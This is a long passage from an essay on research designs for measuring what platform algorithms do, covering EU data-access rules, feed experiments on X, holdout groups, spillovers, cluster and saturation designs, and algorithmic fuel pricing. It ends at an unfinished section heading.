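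The main legal route to platform data is Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, describes two kinds of access. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the company for data already public. Under Article 40(4), they ask a national regulator to approve a request for data the company holds privately. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or children.

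Dating a change requires information about the system, but public data mostly records what users post. Bekavac and Palmieri compared what their sockpuppets received with what Meta's and TikTok's official research tools returned for the same posts. Meta's tool excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool returned 32 of the 186 pieces of information that accompany a post in a web browser. The missing information included labels showing that a platform had moderated a post or ranked it lower, which are the most direct evidence of a change in ranking. Meta has also changed its definition of public content three times since the tool launched, so a researcher unaware of this could mistake a change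 in the dataset for a change in the feed.

Private data could fill the gap. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, Article 40(4) can cover people's recommendation histories and companies' internal documents. But researchers must request specific data without knowing what a company stores. They have also asked for the results of companies' own tests, which would show when a change began and who received it.

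In practice this route has been slow. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague at two Dutch universities applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election, including TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They were rejected on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the application failed five of the seven criteria. For example, the applicants had not justified the data and time frames well enough, and they could not prove their university affiliation because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

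Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained any data by then. In early September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study the AI summaries in Google's search results. AlgorithmWatch itself has described making a request in the week the rules took effect. On 16 September, the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had not yet approved any Article 40(4) application, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital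 Services Act*. Weller's account is probably the correct one because it is more recent.

Enforcement has done more to improve access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X has since promised free access, faster decisions and an end to its contractual ban on researchers collecting public posts automatically. The Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the company six months from July to comply. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

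Other parts of the same law produce records that are available without an application. Platforms must log their moderation decisions in a public database, which the European Commission (2025) says tracks them in almost real time, so a sudden rise in removals can help date a change in enforcement. The large platforms also publish yearly risk assessments and audits, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a searchable library of them on 1 December. These may show that a safeguard exists, but a yearly report can rarely show which week it began.

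Chatbots are only now coming under these rules. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI's resulting duties, including data access, begin in January 2027. Researchers could then ask OpenAI for dated records of changes to the product. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and that it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary conversations.

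## Randomise the setting where possible

Researchers who assign a setting themselves know who had it and since when, so they have much less to reconstruct. Companies can assign it to randomly chosen accounts. Outsiders can also randomise it if users can change the setting themselves, or if software on a user's computer can change it for them.

### Paying people to switch feeds

In 2023, X users could choose between a feed that the company's algorithm selected and ordered and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and was run without X's help. YouGov, a polling company, recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay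 on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups:

| Feed before | Assigned feed | People | Republican priorities | Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | No positive view of Zelensky |
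|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index, which guards against singling out a question that happened to move. The algorithm shifted the index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift.

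Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a liberal shift as large as the conservative shift in the other half. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (affective polarisation).

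About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among the smaller number who ran a browser extension that recorded the feed in use, the figure was 89%. If the 15% who did not report keeping to their feed had spent the whole period on the wrong one, 85% of one group and 15% of the other would have used the algorithm, a gap of 70 percentage points. The effect of using the algorithm would then be about 0.17 standard deviations (0.12 / 0.7), which is larger than the intention-to-treat effect of 0.12 but well inside its interval.

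About 22% of participants dropped out before the final survey, at almost the same rate for both assigned feeds. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave (22.7% versus 20.9%). To check whether this mattered, Gauthier and colleagues removed the highest or lowest answers from whichever group had lost fewer people. This shows how far the estimate could move if the missing people had extreme views. They concluded that dropout did not explain their results.

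### Why turning the algorithm off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow, and that people keep following those accounts after the algorithm is turned off. They compared the posts each feed offered the same users. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists.

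The extension also recorded what these people would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. That feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. A placebo test on the feeds before the experiment found no such difference. A user who returned to the chronological feed would therefore still see accounts that the algorithm had introduced. This could explain why the 2020 Facebook experiment, which also took the algorithm away from existing users, found no change in attitudes.

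The experiment's weakness is that users had chosen their starting feed. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among users who started on the same feed. The experiment therefore supports the conclusions that the algorithm moved the opinions of people who had been using the chronological feed, and that seven weeks without it did not move the opinions of people who had been using the algorithmic feed. It does not show that the two groups responded differently because one had already been exposed to the algorithm, since the 1,206 people in one group may have been different kinds of people from the 3,759 in the other.

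The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero, but they add up to about 0.14 standard deviations, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. It is harder to rule out differences between the people as the explanation. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, used X more often and were more likely to be white, to have a degree and to use X for news.

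Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these recorded differences by reweighting. For example, 63% of the chronological starters had a college education, compared with 56% of the algorithmic starters. To make the first group resemble the second, an analyst counts each college-educated person as 0.89 of a person (56 / 63) and everyone else as 1.19 (44 / 37). After reweighting on all the recorded characteristics, the results stayed the same.

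Reweighting cannot correct for characteristics that nobody recorded. Choosing the chronological feed takes effort, and people who reject a default may want more control over what they read and may react more strongly when an algorithm chooses for them. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this, and an outside expert made the same point to Science Media Centre Spain, adding that occasional users might be less affected.

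The table gives some evidence that the effect persists. After seven weeks on the algorithm, the chronological starters' priorities were close to those of long-standing algorithm users (42.5% against 43.3%), as if they had caught up. But the long-standing users had not been randomly assigned to the algorithm, and on the Trump investigations the chronological starters went past them.

A better test would randomise the history too. Researchers could put chronological users on the algorithm for seven weeks, then return a random half of them to the chronological feed for another seven. If opinions in that half stayed where the algorithm had moved them, the effect would have persisted. The test would need a larger sample, because splitting 580 people in two leaves groups too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. X could also randomly choose the first feed for new accounts,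 which have no history.

These results give a regulator no reason to expect that switching off X's algorithm would make existing users' opinions less conservative within two months. They also don't show that the algorithm never influenced those users.

### Re-ranking a feed from outside

Gauthier and colleagues could test only the two feeds that X offered. A browser extension lets researchers test settings that the company has never built. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to change how much political hostility people saw on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title).

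When a participant opened the algorithmic feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order. Loading took about three seconds longer in every group, including the control groups, so the delay could not explain a difference between them.

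The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of treatment. In one trial of 727 participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel trial of 529 participants, it inserted extra hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, raising exposure by 23%. Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

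| Trial | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Each interval only just excludes zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite treatments produced opposite effects of similar size. Participants probably did not guess what the researchers wanted to hear, since 74% said the extension had no effect on their experience of X.

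Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of growing hostility between American parties. They surveyed people the day after the treatment ended, so this comparison describes the size of the effect, not how long it lasts. The sample consisted of Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The 5% requirement excluded about a quarter of the people screened.

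The result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that switching feeds left affective polarisation unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues compared X's algorithm with a modified version that removed or added one kind of post, while Gauthier and colleagues compared it with a chronological feed, which differs in many ways at once. Piccardi and colleagues' study shows that the amount of hostile content in a feed affects people's feelings. To show that X's algorithm makes users more hostile, a study would also have to show that the algorithm serves more of this content than a specified alternative.

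*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for longer and on more platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either the platform's ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts that encourage understanding across political divides, another demoted insults as well, and a third added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The drop in polarisation was one of three significant results among ten outcomes chosen in advance.

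Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day under the new rankings, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes. Without the experiment, a company could reasonably have predicted that less divisive ranking would reduce the time users spent on every platform.

Long experiments run from outside the platform lose many participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues analysed the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 responded to the final survey. Excluding people who quit after assignment can undo the benefits of randomisation if one version of the feed drives away a particular kind of person. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the groups lost different numbers or kinds of people.

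The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones. Someone who does half her scrolling on a phone gets about half the treatment, so the estimate probably understates what the same ranking would do across every device. A social network with open feeds avoids this problem. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) asked people to use assigned feeds for eight weeks on Bluesky, where anyone can publish a feed.

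### Separating the algorithm from the content

Advertisers can also run experiments on platforms they don't control, but the tools for doing so don't ensure that each version of an advert reaches a similar audience. Suppose an employer tests two wordings of a job advert on Facebook and requests the same audience for both. Meta's algorithm uses each advert's content to predict who will respond and shows it to those people. If women see one version more often, the two versions differ in audience as well as wording.

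Adjusting statistically for who saw each advert does not solve this, because which advert ran affects who sees it, and the algorithm may have picked people who differ in ways the employer cannot see. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, instead add a third version that only the algorithm can tell apart from the first. They tested the design in a seven-day Facebook campaign that showed each version about 33,600 times.

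| Version | What users saw | What the algorithm received | Share shown to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A generic advert | No mention of women | 34.49% |
| 2 | The same generic advert | Text aimed at women | 36.56% |
| 3 | An advert with the line "Women applicants encouraged" | Text aimed at women | 35.86% |

Users could not tell versions 1 and 2 apart, so the difference between them, +2.07 percentage points, is the effect of the algorithm's response to the text. Versions 2 and 3 gave the algorithm the same label, so the difference between them, −0.68 points, is the effect of changing what users saw. An ordinary test of version 1 against version 3 would show only the sum of the two effects, +1.39 points.

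Pal and Susarla say that the algorithm accounts for about three-quarters of the movement, but their data are too noisy to support that. The estimated algorithm effect has a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) of 1.84 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 5.7. None of the three differences is statistically significant. The experiment would need roughly six times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points.

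The design also assumes that the algorithm treats versions 2 and 3 alike even though their visible text differs, which may not hold during a campaign. If women clicked on version 3 less often than the algorithm predicted, it would learn to show that version to fewer women, and part of the apparent effect of the wording would come from the algorithm. Pal and Susarla consider such feedback a likely explanation for the pattern across age groups in their results, though with errors this large the pattern could also be chance.

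The method is still useful for questions about discrimination. A regulator investigating why few women see a job advert needs to know whether the employer's wording or the platform's delivery is responsible, and an ordinary two-version test cannot separate the two.

### When the algorithm learns during the test

Learning can also change the effect of a setting after the researchers stop changing it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a sleep campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until one of the videos appeared in the user's feed.

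Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the other 90%. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group that got the reminders. They followed both groups for another eight weeks. The difference during the campaign is slightly smaller in the weekly averages below.

| Week | Extra late-night use | Extra total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 13.8% | 2.1% |
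| 1 week after | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 weeks after | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 weeks after | 3.6% | 0.4% (not significant) |

These are intention-to-treat effects. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder video, as did 2% of the control group, who could still come across the videos in the ordinary way. Luo and colleagues estimate that receiving one raised late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's late-night use. People who saw a reminder were on the app after 1 a.m., so their usual late-night use was above average and the increase was a smaller percentage of it.

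Luo and colleagues believe that the system had shown some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The reminders gave it that information, and it then recommended more entertainment of the same kind. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the treatment group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most were those that fans of celebrity videos already tended to watch. Live broadcasts, which are outside the recommendation system, did not gain viewers.

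This is good evidence that the feeds changed, but the role of learning is inferred from the pattern of changes. Viewing had already risen in the campaign week, so some of the increase may have come from people enjoying the celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues also cannot rule out that the campaign made people fonder of the platform in general. Learning better explains what happened after the boost ended, when the feeds remained different.

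When a model learns from all users, part of the effect also reaches the control group. Suppose a new ranking rule adds 2 minutes of viewing a day directly, and would add another 3 once the model had learned from everyone's reactions to it. A test on 10% of users would show an effect of 2 minutes, but a full launch would add 5. Luo and colleagues think their estimates are too low for this reason, but the bias is probably small, because only a tenth of users were boosted and much of what the system learns about a person comes from that person's own viewing.

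A company can prevent this by training a separate copy of the model on each group's data alone. The groups should be the same size, because a model trained on data from 10% of users would perform worse than one trained on data from 90%, even if both used the same rule.

### Short tests and holdout groups

A one-week test of the sleep campaign would have correctly shown that it backfired, but would have overstated the later effect on late-night use almost fourfold. Other short tests understate effects. Seven weeks on a chronological feed may be too little time to undo years of following accounts that an algorithm suggested, and Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a platform change. A company that ends every test after two weeks will therefore sometimes launch settings whose benefits disappear and reject settings whose benefits come slowly.

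A holdout group is a random set of users whom a company keeps on the old setting after everyone else has moved to the new one. For example, a chatbot company that changes its system prompt could keep 1% of accounts on the old prompt for a year and compare them every month with the other 99%. Seasons, news and competing products affect both groups alike. Luo and colleagues controlled for the same kinds of influence by following untreated users for eight weeks after the campaign.

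Keeping some users on the old setting from the start is different from switching users back to it later, because the new setting has already changed the people who return. Some companies may prefer to launch first and switch a few users back afterwards, since that delays nobody's access. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right that people keep following the same accounts after the setting changes, comparing the returned users with everyone else could show no effect even though the setting had a large one.

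The necessary size of the holdout depends on the outcome. With 10 million users, a 1% holdout contains 100,000 people. That is enough to detect an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations on something the company records about everyone, such as hours of use. Social outcomes usually require a survey. If 1% of the holdout answers, the company has 1,000 replies and can reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 standard deviations or more. That would have been enough to detect the shift in opinions on X, but not the effect of 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found, which would take nearly 11,000 replies from the holdout alone.

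Holdouts also need maintenance. The company must assign new users to the holdout at the same rate as existing users, or the holdout will gradually become a group of older accounts. If the company makes twenty more changes during the year and the holdout gets none of them, the comparison measures the combined effect of all twenty-one. Keeping a separate holdout for each important change avoids this. When the new setting is a safety measure, the company has to decide how long it can justify withholding it.

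Even a well-maintained holdout only compares two groups living in the same society. Users on the old ranking rule still read posts by friends whose behaviour the new rule has changed, and both groups vote in the same elections.

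## Account for effects that appear only when everyone has the setting

A holdout group shows what a setting does to one user while nearly everyone else has it. A regulator considering a ban on a ranking rule needs to know what would happen if nobody had it. The two effects can differ in size and even direction, because users of the same system also compete for the same jobs and trade with one another.

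### Direct effects, spillovers and the universal effect

Let Y(*d*, *g*) be the outcome for one person or firm, where *d* is 1 if that person or firm has the setting and 0 if not, and *g* is the share of others who have it, from 0 to 1.

- The direct effect is Y(1, *g*) − Y(0, *g*), the result of changing one person's setting while everyone else's stays the same.
- The spillover on a person without the setting is Y(0, *g*) − Y(0, 0). On a person with the setting, it is Y(1, *g*) − Y(1, 0).
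- The universal effect, everyone against no one, is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

Suppose there is one job for every ten applicants, and employers are twice as likely to pick an applicant with an AI-written cover letter as one without.

| Rivals with AI-written letters | Chance of a job with one | Chance of a job without one | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Half | 13.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 points |
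| All | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

An applicant who gets the tool before any of her rivals doubles her chance of a job. Once everyone has it, each applicant is back at 10%, because the tool has created no jobs. The universal effect is zero, and it is the sum of two parts:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] = 10 − 10 = 0

The first bracket is the direct effect when no rival has the tool. The second is the general-equilibrium effect, the part of the universal effect that arises because prices, competitors or other people adjust.

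If the company gives the tool to a random half of applicants, it will find success rates of 13.3% with the tool and 6.7% without it, and report a gain of 6.7 points. This correctly estimates the direct effect when half of all rivals have the tool. If the company uses it to forecast a full launch, it must assume that *g* does not matter, so that a person's outcome depends only on her own setting. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. It is safe enough for a spelling checker that people use on private notes, but false for cover letters. The company could not learn this from its test, because *g* was one half throughout.

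An ordinary test tends to overstate the effect of a launch when users compete and understate it when they encourage one another. For example, if a better sharing button leads people to send more videos, their friends in the control group may send more back, which narrows the gap between the groups.

### A simulated market where the true effects are known

A researcher can run the same simulated market with and without a setting, which is impossible with a real market. *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?* (Demiroglu, 2026) simulates markets in which a few firms sell the same product. In each of 20,000 rounds, every firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms learn by trial and error which quantities earn the most. After 2,500 rounds, half of them start getting a subsidy, which stands in for the setting. The subsidy is 5 per unit, and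 each unit costs about 20 to make.

Demiroglu reran each market with the same random draws but different subsidies. With four firms, the average changes in a firm's profit were as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in profit |
|---|---|
| One firm gets the subsidy and its rivals' subsidies stay the same (direct effect) | +124.6 |
| All four firms get it, against none (universal effect) | +45.6 |
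| Two firms get it, against none: effect on those two | +101.5 |
| Two firms get it, against none: effect on the other two | −50.0 |
| Two firms get it: those two against the other two | +151.5 |

In a real market, an analyst could make only the last comparison. It gives more than three times the universal effect.

A version of the market simple enough to work out by hand shows why. Suppose every firm's cost is exactly 20 a unit, or 15 with the subsidy, and each firm chooses its most profitable quantity given what the others produce. The price is 100 plus the four firms' unit costs, all divided by five. The number of units each firm sells equals the price minus its own unit cost, and its profit is the square of that number. With no subsidies, the price is (100 + 80) / 5 = 36, so each firm sells 16 units and earns 256.

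| Firms with the subsidy | Price | Profit with the subsidy | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | – | 256 |
| 1 | 35 | 400 | 225 |
| 2 | 34 | 361 | 196 |
| 3 | 33 | 324 | 169 |
| 4 | 32 | 289 | – |

If only one firm receives the subsidy, it produces more and takes sales from its rivals, so its profit rises by 144. When all four receive it, they all produce more, the price falls to 32, and most of the money goes to customers. Each firm's profit then rises by only 33.

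When two firms have the subsidy, they earn 165 more than the other two (361 − 196). Only 105 of this is a gain for the subsidised firms. The other 60 is a loss to their rivals, whose profit the subsidy cut from 256 to 196. An analyst who compares the two groups therefore counts harm to the comparison group as a benefit to the treated group.

The 165 is also larger than the direct effect, which averages 132 in this market. A firm with the subsidy has one subsidised rival, while a firm without it has two, so the comparison combines the value of the subsidy with the advantage of having fewer subsidised rivals. Demiroglu suggests the same reason for the gap between 125 and 151 in the simulation but did not test it. The simulated firms also earned about a fifth more than firms would in the simple version, so the numbers differ even though the pattern is the same.

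As the market grew from four firms to eight, the gap between the usual comparison and the direct effect shrank from 22% of the direct effect to 13%. But the comparison still overstated the universal effect by 230% to 430% in markets of four to eight firms where half had the subsidy.

Varying the treated share from market to market removes most of this error. Suppose some of the simple markets have one subsidised firm, others two and others three. Firms with the subsidy earn 400, 361 and 324 with zero, one and two subsidised rivals. Repeating the last fall of 37 gives 287 with three. Firms without the subsidy earn 225, 196 and 169 with one, two and three subsidised rivals, and adding the first fall of 29 back to 225 gives 254 with none. The estimated universal effect is 287 − 254 = 33, which is correct, even though no observed market had all or none of its firms subsidised.

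Demiroglu did this statistically, with a quarter, half or three-quarters of the firms subsidised in each market. When subsidies were random, the machine-learning estimates came within 10% of the effect of subsidising every firm, for markets of four to eight firms. When certain kinds of firm were more likely to get the subsidy, the estimates for eight firms were about a quarter too low. The estimates were also far off for 12 and 16 firms, but many of those simulated firms had not settled into steady behaviour, so that result is weak evidence about the method.

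### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The cover-letter tool had a large direct effect and no universal effect. Pricing software at German petrol stations seems to have shown the opposite pattern. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after such software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a federal regulator in real time, so the researchers had detailed prices nationwide.

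No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from structural breaks in the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, list four signs in their 2023 summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest breaks in at least two of these signs fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

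Stations choose whether to adopt the software, so its apparent effect on margins may be confounded. A manager might buy it just after a nearby competitor closes, when margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which influences whether a station adopts but affects its margins in no other way. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted, as an indication of whether head office was supporting the software. A head office that pays for software nationally is not reacting to one local closure. The instrument would fail if head offices introduced other changes at the same time, such as a new pricing policy, because the estimate would then include their effects.

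Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local competitor saw no rise. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov estimated that rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted.

Suppose researchers had instead given the software to a random half of all stations in a country made up of two-station towns. Half of the stations with the software would have a rival that also had it, and their margins would rise by 40%. Margins would not change at any other station. The researchers would measure a 20% rise, half the effect of giving the software to every station. If they gave it to only 1% of stations, they would measure a 0.4% rise and probably conclude that the software was harmless.

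The likely mechanism is faster retaliation. In markets where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains little from a cut that its rival matches at once. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which fits software that learns slowly. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

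The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. The 2020 version put the rise in two-station markets at 38%, while another early abstract, listed under Assad alone, put it at 28%. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a talk by Ershov, gave 30% for markets with two or three stations. The working papers and the published article all report that margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted.

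Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had better information about adoption in Sweden, because he knew which station used which algorithm and when. Margins at stations using AI were somewhat lower on average. Only a handful of Swedish stations used AI between 2021 and 2023, so few could have had an AI rival. The Swedish result is therefore closer to a direct effect at low *g*, and it neither contradicts the German finding nor confirms that margins would rise if every station adopted AI.

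### Randomising whole clusters

The simplest way to estimate a universal effect is to divide people into clusters, which are groups who deal mostly with one another, such as towns or circles of friends, and give the setting to some clusters but not others. If spillovers stay inside the clusters, people in the treated clusters live as if everyone had the setting, and people in the control clusters live as if no one did. The difference in outcomes between the two groups of clusters then estimates the universal effect.

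Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, compared this design with an ordinary test on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They sorted about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters, based on follows, messages and video shares between users. They tested the same set of adjustments to video ranking and the sharing menu in two simultaneous experiments, one that assigned individual users and one that assigned whole clusters.

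| | Users assigned individually | Whole clusters assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Rise in the percentage of users who shared anything | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Shares that stayed within the sender's group | 49.7% | 90.4% |

Min and colleagues attribute the gap to spillovers. People who receive a video tend to share something in return, and in the user-level test about half of those recipients were in the control group. The 90.4% figure overstates how isolated the clusters were because it covers only shares between people in the experiment. Across the whole platform, only 44.7% of sharing was within a cluster. Treated users exchanged many videos with people who had the old menu, so even 26.6% may understate the effect of a full launch.

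Assigning settings by cluster makes an experiment less precise because people in the same cluster resemble one another. It multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the cluster size and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. With 100 towns of 1,000 users each and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 11, so 100,000 users give about the same precision as 9,100 users assigned individually.

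Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by using each cluster's earlier behaviour to predict its outcome and analysing only the difference from the prediction. On Kuaishou, this cut the variance of one estimate by 94%. In a simple comparison of the groups, the estimated effect on the number of users still active a week later was 0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32% to 0.66%. After the adjustment, the estimate was 0.12%, with an interval from 0.001% to 0.24%.

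Isolating the clusters can also change what the researchers are measuring. On a video platform, a company can put creators and viewers into separate small markets, so that treated creators compete only with one another for treated viewers. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this separation on a large content platform without changing any other setting. When viewers could see videos from only 10% of creators instead of 70%, the time they spent on unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. In a smaller market, with 2% of creators and viewers, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

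Shen and colleagues' explanation is that a smaller catalogue contains fewer videos that suit any given viewer. The treated and control markets shrink equally, so comparing them is still fair, but the result applies to a platform with a fraction of the real one's content. A company can measure the effect of the smaller catalogue in advance by running the separate markets with identical settings.

Clusters don't help when everyone deals with everyone else. Sellers on a national online marketplace serve buyers in every town, so if the clusters were towns, most sales would cross cluster boundaries.

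### Varying the share from area to area

In a saturation design, researchers randomly assign each area a share of people who will get the setting, then randomly choose those people. The classic example is a French trial of job-placement help for young graduates, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013). The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then offered the help to a random selection of that share of eligible jobseekers.

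The design allows three comparisons. Comparing people with and without the offer in the same area gives the direct effect at that area's share. Comparing people without the offer in a 75% area with people in a 0% area gives the spillover. Comparing 100% areas with 0% areas gives the universal effect without the extrapolation Demiroglu needed.

After eight months, graduates who had received the offer were more likely to have a stable job than those who had not. The advantage later faded, and part of it seems to have come at the expense of graduates without the offer, especially in weak labour markets. The programme appears to have brought very little net benefit. An ordinary trial would have shown only the gap at eight months, and a government testing a job-search chatbot would face the same problem.

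A saturation design requires many areas. The French trial had 235, but only 47 for each share of graduates given the offer, and an area in which nobody gets the offer adds nothing to the estimate of the direct effect. The areas must also be separate, because a graduate who commutes to the next town spreads the spillover there.

Leaving out the highest adoption shares saves money but can hide the effect. In a two-station town, a researcher who tested the pricing software only with neither station or one station using it would see no change in margins and might predict none at full adoption. The German study suggests margins would rise by almost 40% if both stations used it.

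The share *g* is a simplification, because which people have the setting can matter as much as how many. A person's friends may influence her more than strangers do, and national prices may affect everyone. *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification* (Park and Yang, 2026) examines studies that model only one of these channels when both operate. In large samples, under the paper's assumptions, the standard method for either channel still estimates that channel correctly but leaves out the other. A researcher who measures only spillovers between friends should therefore not report them as the total spillover.

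### Switching a whole market back and forth

If a ride-hailing company tests a price rule on half of a city's passengers, it also affects the other half, because both halves depend on the same drivers. With a switchback design, the company can instead alternate the whole city between the new rule and the old one every two hours, changing the order from day to day so that each rule covers a fair share of rush hours. This design needs only one market, and everyone in that market has the same rule at any moment.

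The design works if the effect of one period does not carry over into the next. Suppose the new rule raises the number of trips by 10%, but drivers take an hour to adjust fully each time the rule changes. During the two hours with the new rule, trips average 7.5% above normal. During the two hours with the old rule, they still average 2.5% above normal because the effect takes time to fade. The company would estimate an effect of 5%. If it dropped the first hour of each period, it would get the correct 10% but lose half its data.

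The on and off periods must be longer than the time people need to adjust, and the study needs many of them, so this design doesn't work for most slow social outcomes. If margins at petrol stations take a year to respond to software, each period would have to last well over a year. Some people on X kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced, which would have carried its influence into the periods when it was off.

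### Changing prices slightly

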